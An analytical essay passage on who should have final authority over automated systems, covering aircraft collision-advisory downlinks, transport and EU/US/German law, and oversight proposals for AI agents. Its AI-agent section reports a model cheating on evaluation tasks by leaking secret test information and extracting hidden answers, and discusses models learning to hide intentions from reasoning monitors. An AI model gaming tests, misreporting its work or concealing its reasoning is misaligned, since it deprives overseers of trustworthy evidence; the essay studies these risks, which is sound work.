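The light was still useful because it would have shown whether the control system had failed to cut the power. The danger came from taking the light as proof of the result when it confirmed only the command.

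### Sending resolution advisories to controllers

A controller usually learns about a resolution advisory only when the pilot reports it by radio. The BFU found that these reports could be late or get lost. At Überlingen, part of the Boeing's report was incomprehensible because both pilots were transmitting at once. In 2004, the BFU recommended that ICAO start developing an automatic link, known as *RA downlink*, to send advisories to controllers. According to a paper presented to ICAO the year before, aircraft equipment could already report advisories, but hardly anything on the ground received or displayed them.

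According to SKYbrary's *RA Downlink* (2025), pilots tell controllers about only 48 per cent of the collision-avoidance advisories that instruct them to climb or descend. EUROCONTROL's *FARADS (Feasibility of ACAS RA Downlink Study) Close-out Report* (2007) describes a model in which a controller became aware of an advisory after 30 seconds on average. With an automatic downlink, the controller would know within 9 seconds in 95 per cent of cases. Since an advisory comes about 35 seconds or less before the closest approach, most of the downlink's benefit depends on the controller knowing about 20 seconds sooner.

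Trials gave encouraging but weak evidence. EUROCONTROL's *RADE-1 Experimental Report* (2009) describes a 2003 experiment in which most of the 30 controllers saw clear benefits, but they only watched recorded traffic. Its *RADE-2A Experimental Report* (2007) describes a trial in which 12 controllers directed simulated traffic in 48 runs, 24 of them with advisories on the screen. Controllers contradicted an advisory twice, both times without the display. Even if the display made no difference, two such errors in separate runs would both occur without it about a quarter of the time.

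The display also helped controllers remember what had happened when a pilot's or controller's error had caused the advisory. It did not reduce losses of separation. The experimental report found no sign that controllers neglected other aircraft, but the close-out report warned that they might have understood the encounter better by giving less attention to other aircraft. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink* states that later simulations at Langen in Germany could not reproduce authentic advisories and were inconclusive about safety.

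*Why TCAS Downlinking Is a Bad Idea* (Auld, 2015) presents the objection of the international controllers' federation. Auld argues that a pilot's spoken report confirms that there is an advisory, that the crew are following it and that they are leaving their assigned path, while an automatic message confirms none of these. He probably overstates the first point, since according to SKYbrary a controller is unlikely to see an advisory that the pilot doesn't have. He is right about the other two, which matter a great deal because European radar data suggest that pilots fully follow only about half of advisories.

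The display could therefore mislead a controller who took it as proof of what the aircraft was about to do. Under UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the controller's duty to leave the aircraft alone starts only with the pilot's report. If the screen shows "climb" but the aircraft is descending and the pilot has reported nothing, the controller must decide whether to speak. Silence might leave the pilot's error uncorrected, but an instruction might arrive just as the pilot starts to respond. Licu reports that some people oppose the link because it could encourage controllers to intervene when they must hold back. The information may also be out of date, since the screen could still show "climb" for several seconds after the advisory reverses to "descend".

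EUROCONTROL's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Resolution Advisory (RA) Downlink Workshop Report* (2009) records that the American regulator had no plans for such a display, partly because many advisories require no change of path and partly because pilots who ignored one could cause confusion. Britain's regulator asked its air traffic service not to use the function. Other countries have introduced it, though as of 2025 ICAO had published no provisions for its use.

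On this evidence, the display is useful as a warning not to order a climb or descent, but it is a poor predictor of what the aircraft will do. For controllers who have no report, EUROCONTROL's guide recommends ordering turns when two aircraft are very close, because turns don't conflict with an advisory to climb or descend. The pilot may be too busy to turn, but the instruction is reasonably safe whether or not there is an advisory.

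### Checking the work of AI agents

An AI agent can report on understanding, execution and effect in one sentence, such as "I fixed the fault and all the tests pass", but all of that evidence comes from the system that did the work. The agent's account is most useful before the work starts. If the agent restates the task and its plan, the supervisor can catch a misunderstanding while it is still easy to correct, as with a readback. A summary at the end is weaker evidence, because an agent that skipped the tests can write the same sentence.

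An action log is better evidence of execution than the agent's own report, if software outside the agent's control writes the log. Even a reliable log covers only what the agent did. It may show that the agent ran a test without showing that the test was good or that the agent hadn't changed it first.

The supervisor can also test the result. Tests are closer to the intended effect, but an agent can pass one without doing the task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's *50 per cent time horizon*, which is how long people need to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

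METR counted an attempt as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task prohibited. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it treated the cheating attempts.

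| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the tests' reliable range |

The model and its work were the same in all three rows, yet the highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* put the lowest, 11.3 hours, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026. The highest, 270 hours, is nearly seven working weeks. Someone who saw only the test scores would have thought the model was an extraordinary advance.

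None of the three figures is a reliable measure of ability, and METR considered none of them robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. It may also overstate ability, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR concluded from the long-term trend and other test results that the model was not far beyond its rivals, but OpenAI had supplied the test results. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's report. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

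A supervisor can also monitor an agent's written reasoning, the text many models produce while working out what to do. This can reveal a misunderstanding or a plan to cheat before the agent acts, and can explain a log entry that looks harmless on its own. But the reasoning comes from the system under supervision. If developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out while behaving just as badly. METR therefore approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its written reasoning. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

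METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it might become more worried if future models showed much less misconduct, since they may have learned to avoid detection. The formula for the stuck valve shows why. Suppose a monitor catches 80 per cent of bad plans and raises no false alarms. When it finds nothing, the odds of a bad plan fall to a fifth of what they were. If a later model learns to hide its plans so well that the monitor catches only 10 per cent, the supervisor sees the same clean record, but it lowers the odds by only a tenth.

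To tell these cases apart, the supervisor could plant known examples of misconduct, much as a developer might plant bad permission requests to test a user. The planted examples must resemble what a capable model would write, which is hard to ensure. For many tasks, checking the result separately is simpler. If an agent was told to pay a supplier, the company can look at its bank statement. If the agent was told to repair a website, someone can open the site from a computer that the agent doesn't control.

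## Rules and proposals on who has the final say

Besides deciding who prevails in a disagreement, a rule about the final say may need to specify what information the supervisor must receive, who can stop the system and who is responsible for the result. Transport law dealt with these questions long before computers, and it often gave authority to the person at the scene.

### Crews, masters and commanders

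On North American single-track railways, the dispatcher decided where trains would meet because nobody else had information about all of them. But the Standard Code made the conductor and the engineer responsible for the safety of their own train, and required them to take the safe course when in doubt. The crew could refuse to move a train the dispatcher had authorised, but they couldn't choose a different meeting place. A veto suits a railway because a stopped train is usually safe as long as somebody warns the next one.

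A 2008 rule from the American railway regulator gives a similar veto to staff who push wagons or operate switches by hand. They can challenge an instruction that they believe, in good faith, would break certain operating rules. The railway can't make the challenger carry out the instruction until the challenge is resolved. It can ask another employee to do it, but only after telling that employee about the challenge. This gives the second employee the kind of warning that the Lion Air crew needed from the crew who flew their aircraft the evening before.

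Under SOLAS, no one, including the owner, may prevent a ship's master from making a decision the master judges necessary for safety at sea. A related code requires the shipping company to state in its procedures that the master has overriding authority on safety and pollution. The master can see the weather, though the company may know more about the cargo or the port's finances.

In most harbours, the master keeps final responsibility for the ship's navigation even after a local pilot comes aboard, although the pilot knows the channel better. International watchkeeping standards require the two to exchange information about local conditions and how the ship handles. The Panama Canal is an exception, because its rules give the canal's pilot control of the ship's navigation.

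International aviation rules give the commander of an aircraft final authority over it. But under American rules, a pilot must follow a controller's clearance except in an emergency or in response to a resolution advisory, and must report any departure from it to the controller as soon as possible. A pilot who breaks a rule in an emergency may also have to justify the decision later, because the regulator can demand a written report. The 2003 ICAO change greatly narrowed the commander's authority when a resolution advisory is in force.

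These rules work partly because masters, pilots and train crews share the danger. A captain who wrongly overrules the company may drown with the passengers. The controller in a pumping station and an AI agent have no such stake, so their better information is a weaker reason to give them the same authority.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

In 1960, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people may be too slow to correct a fast machine even if they have the right to do so. For example, by the time a driver has seen a wall and reacted, the car may already have hit it.

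Wiener argued that if a machine acts quickly and irreversibly, its supervisor won't have the data needed to intervene until the action is over. He concluded that people should be sure beforehand that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. One of his examples was a draughts program that had learned from experience and could beat the man who wrote it.

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, published a refutation in the same journal a few months later. He denied that a machine could have a will of its own. Any intentions it seemed to have were its programmer's, or followed from them by rules the programmer had supplied. He argued that, apart from occasional malfunctions, a machine's output came entirely from what people had put into it.

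Samuel's reply doesn't answer Wiener's most relevant point here, that a machine can follow its programmer's rules perfectly and still do something the programmer would have stopped, given time. MCAS had no will of its own, yet it pushed down the noses of two 737 MAXs. Samuel's description also fits modern AI systems less well than his own program, because developers train these systems on examples and rewards and don't write most of the rules the systems follow. When GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the hidden answers to its tests, the behaviour came from its training, but knowing that was little help in predicting it.

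Wiener's own remedy is for people to get the purpose right before they start the machine. This is hard because a supervisor who has never thought of a cracked pipe can't include it in the purpose. Most later rules are therefore also meant to preserve some means of intervening.

### Four current laws and directives

The table compares four rules for very different machines. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated decisions about people in the European Union, such as the refusal of a loan. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and policing. Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, and the table uses the January 2023 version. Germany's road traffic law has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021.

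| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 14 | Directive 3000.09 | German road traffic law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who prevails | A human reviewer, usually if the person affected asks for one | The person overseeing the system | Commanders and operators, but an activated weapon may select and attack targets | Supervisor and vehicle can each block certain manoeuvres |
| What information the supervisor must receive | Not specified | Enough to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies and interpret its output | Clear feedback on the system's status | Data for judging the manoeuvre the vehicle proposes |
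| Who can stop the system | Not covered | The overseer | The operator | The supervisor, and the vehicle itself |
| Who answers for the result | The organisation that controls the data | The provider for the design, the deployer for its use | The people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon | The vehicle's keeper, usually even without fault |

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

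The word "solely" might let an organisation escape the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this with guidance that token human involvement doesn't count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on the score when it accepts or refuses a customer. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court considered real as well as formal authority.

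In November 2025, the European Commission proposed clarifying that a company can rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. Britain replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement". That wording covers decisions that a person merely rubber-stamps, but a regulator can enforce it only by finding out what the reviewer did.

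Article 14 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output, stop the system in a safe state, and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest goal, since students in Skitka's study who had learned about this kind of error followed fewer wrong recommendations but missed just as many events that the automated system failed to announce.

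When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two qualified people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for policing and border control. The second check adds little if both people look at the same blurred photographs.

No high-risk system has to meet these requirements yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the starting date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into products that already have safety legislation, the requirements start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

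Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every attack, though many people assume it does. A commander may exercise judgment hours before an attack, by choosing where and when to activate the weapon. The weapon must then complete its attacks within a period and an area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator.

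The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some operator-supervised systems that defend occupied bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment, such as incoming missiles, rather than people. The Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 did similar work. The need to respond quickly supports the exemption, but those losses show that a defensive system can make fatal mistakes even under human supervision.

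**German road traffic law.** The German law comes closest to dividing authority according to who has which information. Suppose a driverless bus stops behind a broken-down lorry and could pass it only by crossing a solid white line. The software may not break a traffic rule by its own choice, so the law sets out these steps:

1. The vehicle puts itself in a low-risk state, normally by stopping safely.
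2. It proposes one or more manoeuvres to a remote *technical supervisor* and sends the data needed to judge them.
3. The supervisor approves a manoeuvre only if the data are good enough to assess it and it wouldn't endanger traffic.
4. The vehicle carries it out.

The supervisor approves manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes, but doesn't have to steer. The supervisor can also specify a manoeuvre, but the vehicle must check it and refuse if it would endanger anyone. The supervisor can switch off the automated driving at any time, after which the vehicle puts itself in a low-risk state.

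Each side can therefore block a move that its own information shows to be dangerous, and if they disagree, the vehicle stays where it is. How well any veto works depends largely on whether the default is safe. A stopped bus is usually safe, although a stopped fleet can block a city, as remote taxi staff found during the San Francisco power cut. The rule would work less well at the pumping station, where leaving the valve alone could flood a street or cut off a hospital's water.

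### Proposals for AI agents

An AI agent may take thousands of actions in a day, on many kinds of task, so its supervisor can't review each one as the German supervisor does. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) accept that people can't approve every step of a long task. They recommend that people make decisions at defined intervention points, which depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Their report accompanies the 2026 *Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries.

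A framework from Singapore's government sets out four triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. Under these rules, an agent that manages a company's accounts could sort invoices freely but would need approval before paying a new supplier. People should also pay more attention to an agent's questions if it asks fewer of them. In Tong's warehouse example, the robot's question was useful only because the operator knew that the robot didn't ask every time.

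The third trigger is the hardest to apply, because somebody has to notice that the behaviour is unusual. If the agent has to flag its own anomalies, the supervisor depends on the system she is checking. Bengio and colleagues recommend that the monitoring run independently of the agent. The flow meter beyond the pumping station's valve works on the same principle.

Their companion report also states that people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, using controls that the agent can't tamper with. An agent can be stopped in stages. One scheme from IBM first limits how often the agent can use its tools, then cuts off sensitive resources, and ends with a kill switch. Halting an agent doesn't restore the files it has deleted, so whoever controls the environment in which it runs is responsible for undoing its effects where necessary.

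Under the same proposals, an agent gains autonomy by proving reliable. This is sensible if its record covers the kind of work it will be given authority over. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent fails in fewer than one payment in 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 payments without a failure. Well-drafted emails wouldn't count towards that total, and neither would payments that a person had corrected first, as Azevedo's account of masking shows. An agent that works exactly as designed but pursues the wrong goals could also build up an excellent record, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their controls don't address such agents.

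Agents increasingly give work to other agents, which makes it harder to say who the supervisor is. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), proposes rules for this kind of delegation. A trusted agent would work with little intervention, while a less trusted one would have spending limits and mandatory oversight. An agent that passed on part of its task could grant only the permissions needed for that part. A travel assistant with access to its user's email and bank account might let a second agent read flight prices, but nothing more.

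Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only easy tasks. For example, an agent that succeeds in 99.9 per cent of 990 easy tasks and half of 10 hard ones still has an overall success rate of 99.4 per cent. They suggest separate credentials for particular skills, which would help if the issuer had tested each skill properly.

Another proposal is to delegate a task only if someone can check the result at a reasonable cost. If nobody can, the delegator would split the task into smaller pieces until each can be checked. This works well for software with good tests, but less well for a task such as advising a company whether to close a factory, because the figures for wages, rent and sales can all be correct and the recommendation still wrong.

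Tomašev and colleagues propose assigning responsibility through a *liability firebreak*. Suppose a user's assistant hires a second agent, which hires a third. At certain points in the chain, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the user for renewed authority. Because software has no money of its own, accepting liability protects the user only if a company or an insurer pays. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents put up a deposit, but the loss could be larger than the deposit.

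The proposal by Tomašev and colleagues doesn't fully settle who should prevail in a disagreement. They think an agent should be assertive enough to challenge a human error but remain open to "valid overrides". The agent has the final say if it determines which overrides are valid, but it can only object if the user determines this. For irreversible actions, they want explicit human confirmation, so the user clearly has a veto.

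### Meaningful human control

Several of these proposals draw on the idea of *meaningful human control*. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in 2013 in a report on British autonomous weapons. It soon became central to United Nations discussions of such weapons, partly because people who disagreed about a ban could all support the idea. The term still has no agreed definition, and the United States has criticised it as subjective.

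The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined "meaningful human control" more exactly in 2018 with two conditions. *Tracking* means that the system responds to the reasons that matter to the relevant people. *Tracing* means that its actions can be traced to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for it. They based these conditions on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility.

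Neither condition requires somebody to press a button. A car that brakes for a child may satisfy both, even though the driver does nothing, because it responds to a reason everyone cares about and its engineers understood what they had built. A pumping station that floods a valve chamber while a repair crew is inside fails the tracking condition, even if its office has a reliable stop button. MCAS seems to have failed the tracing condition on the Lion Air flight, at least for the pilots, because nobody had told them it existed.

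Liu and Xu propose dividing authority by risk. AI could decide routine, low-risk matters alone. At moderate risk, it would make proposals under human supervision. At high risk, as in robotic surgery or the use of weapons, it would only support a human decision. A physician who disputed a diagnosis, for example, would have to be able to change it and see the change take effect.

This scheme is simple, but risk alone is a poor guide to who should decide. When two aircraft are on a collision course, the risk is extremely high, but the machine's instruction rightly takes precedence because the pilots have less information and almost no time. Liu and Xu cite a more useful definition from Boardman and Butcher, which requires that people can make informed choices in time to influence the system. If they can't, giving them the final say at the highest risk level makes them responsible for decisions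 they have little control over.

### Green's objection

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green makes a broader version of this criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Some of the policies restrict decisions made solely by a computer, some emphasise that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and some require human involvement to be meaningful.

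Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies ask, such as reliably noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Second, the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them. An agency or vendor can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and that official gets the blame if something goes wrong.

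Tomašev and colleagues call this position a *moral crumple zone*, a term from the anthropologist Madeleine Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, a person with nominal control over an automated system can absorb the blame, protecting the people who designed or bought it.

The experiments on automation bias support the first part of Green's argument, as do the bail decisions in which 90 per cent of judges who overrode the algorithm did worse than it. But the other 10 per cent did better, so this evidence does not show that nobody can oversee an algorithm. The evidence for the second part is weaker. A policy can provide an excuse that nobody uses, and showing that agencies adopted worse algorithms because they had promised human oversight would require comparing them with agencies that had not promised it.

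For AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could make the systems worse. Suppose a developer trains an agent on whether users approve its plans. A tired user approves a plan because its summary is short and confidently worded. Training then makes such summaries more common, which makes later plans easier to approve without reading. This loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk and don't measure it in a deployed system. They also note that rules list what overseers must be able to do but rarely address whether people can do it at each decision.

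### Three replies

Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual to the institution. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could proceed only with approval.

Suppose a benefits office plans to have staff check an algorithm that gets 500 of 10,000 cases wrong. In a trial, the staff correct 150 of those errors but also overturn 200 correct decisions, which leaves 550 errors. The office might still want people to make the decisions for other reasons, but it couldn't present their review as a protection against error. Under Green's proposal, the office would discover this before anyone lost their benefits.

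Some rules already include a review of this kind, although officials conduct it and the public doesn't vote. The American directive requires senior approval for most autonomous weapons. In Germany, a federal authority must license the driverless vehicle and a regional one must approve the area where it will run. But an approval of an AI agent can quickly go out of date. Bengio and colleagues note that an agent which keeps information between sessions may no longer behave as it did when somebody approved it. The vendor may also replace the underlying model several times a year, which is too often for an approval process that takes six months. An agency could instead repeat a standard set of tests after each change and reserve the full review for new uses.

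Another reply is that people oversee AI badly because they have bad tools. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and list dozens of possible improvements. A reviewer could record her own decision before she sees the agent's, so that it doesn't influence her. Software could check everything that doesn't need judgement, such as whether an invoice matches an order, and group related actions for her to assess together. Her employer could plant errors in the agent's work and give her a break or more training if she missed them.

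Mitchell and colleagues argue that tools alone won't be enough, because even a perfect display can't help somebody who is exhausted or has lost the skill to judge what it shows. Employers would also have to keep reviewers' jobs separate from the jobs of people who benefit from approval, and stop rewarding reviewers for speed. These are good suggestions, but most still need testing in work with AI agents, and some have drawbacks. For example, if an employer measures how long reviews take, reviewers can learn to wait a minute before approving. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance.

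Under a third group of arguments, people should keep authority even if this reduces accuracy, because somebody has to answer for the decision. According to Liu and Xu, an AI system's behaviour must be traceable to people, and giving up control completely makes responsibility unclear and damages public trust. A defendant in court may also reasonably want a decision from somebody who can listen, give reasons and be held to them, even if an algorithm would be right slightly more often.

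This is the strongest argument for human authority where the algorithm is more accurate, but supporters should state how many extra errors that authority causes. If a system is right 95 per cent of the time alone and 93 per cent of the time when a person has the final say, the person's authority adds 200 errors in every 10,000 cases. That may be acceptable when a court can correct the errors on appeal, but it is much harder to defend when they are missed cancers.

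Accountability also doesn't always require a person to make each decision. Under German law, the keeper of a driverless bus must carry insurance and is liable for the harm the bus causes, usually without proof of a mistake. An injured pedestrian can get compensation even if no person chose the manoeuvre. Compensation isn't enough where the law punishes individuals, as it does for war crimes, because a court needs to establish what a particular person knew and intended. But a commander who has two seconds to approve a target based on the weapon's own report may know very little. The court could learn more from the earlier decision to activate the weapon, when the commander had time to ask what it could and couldn't recognise.
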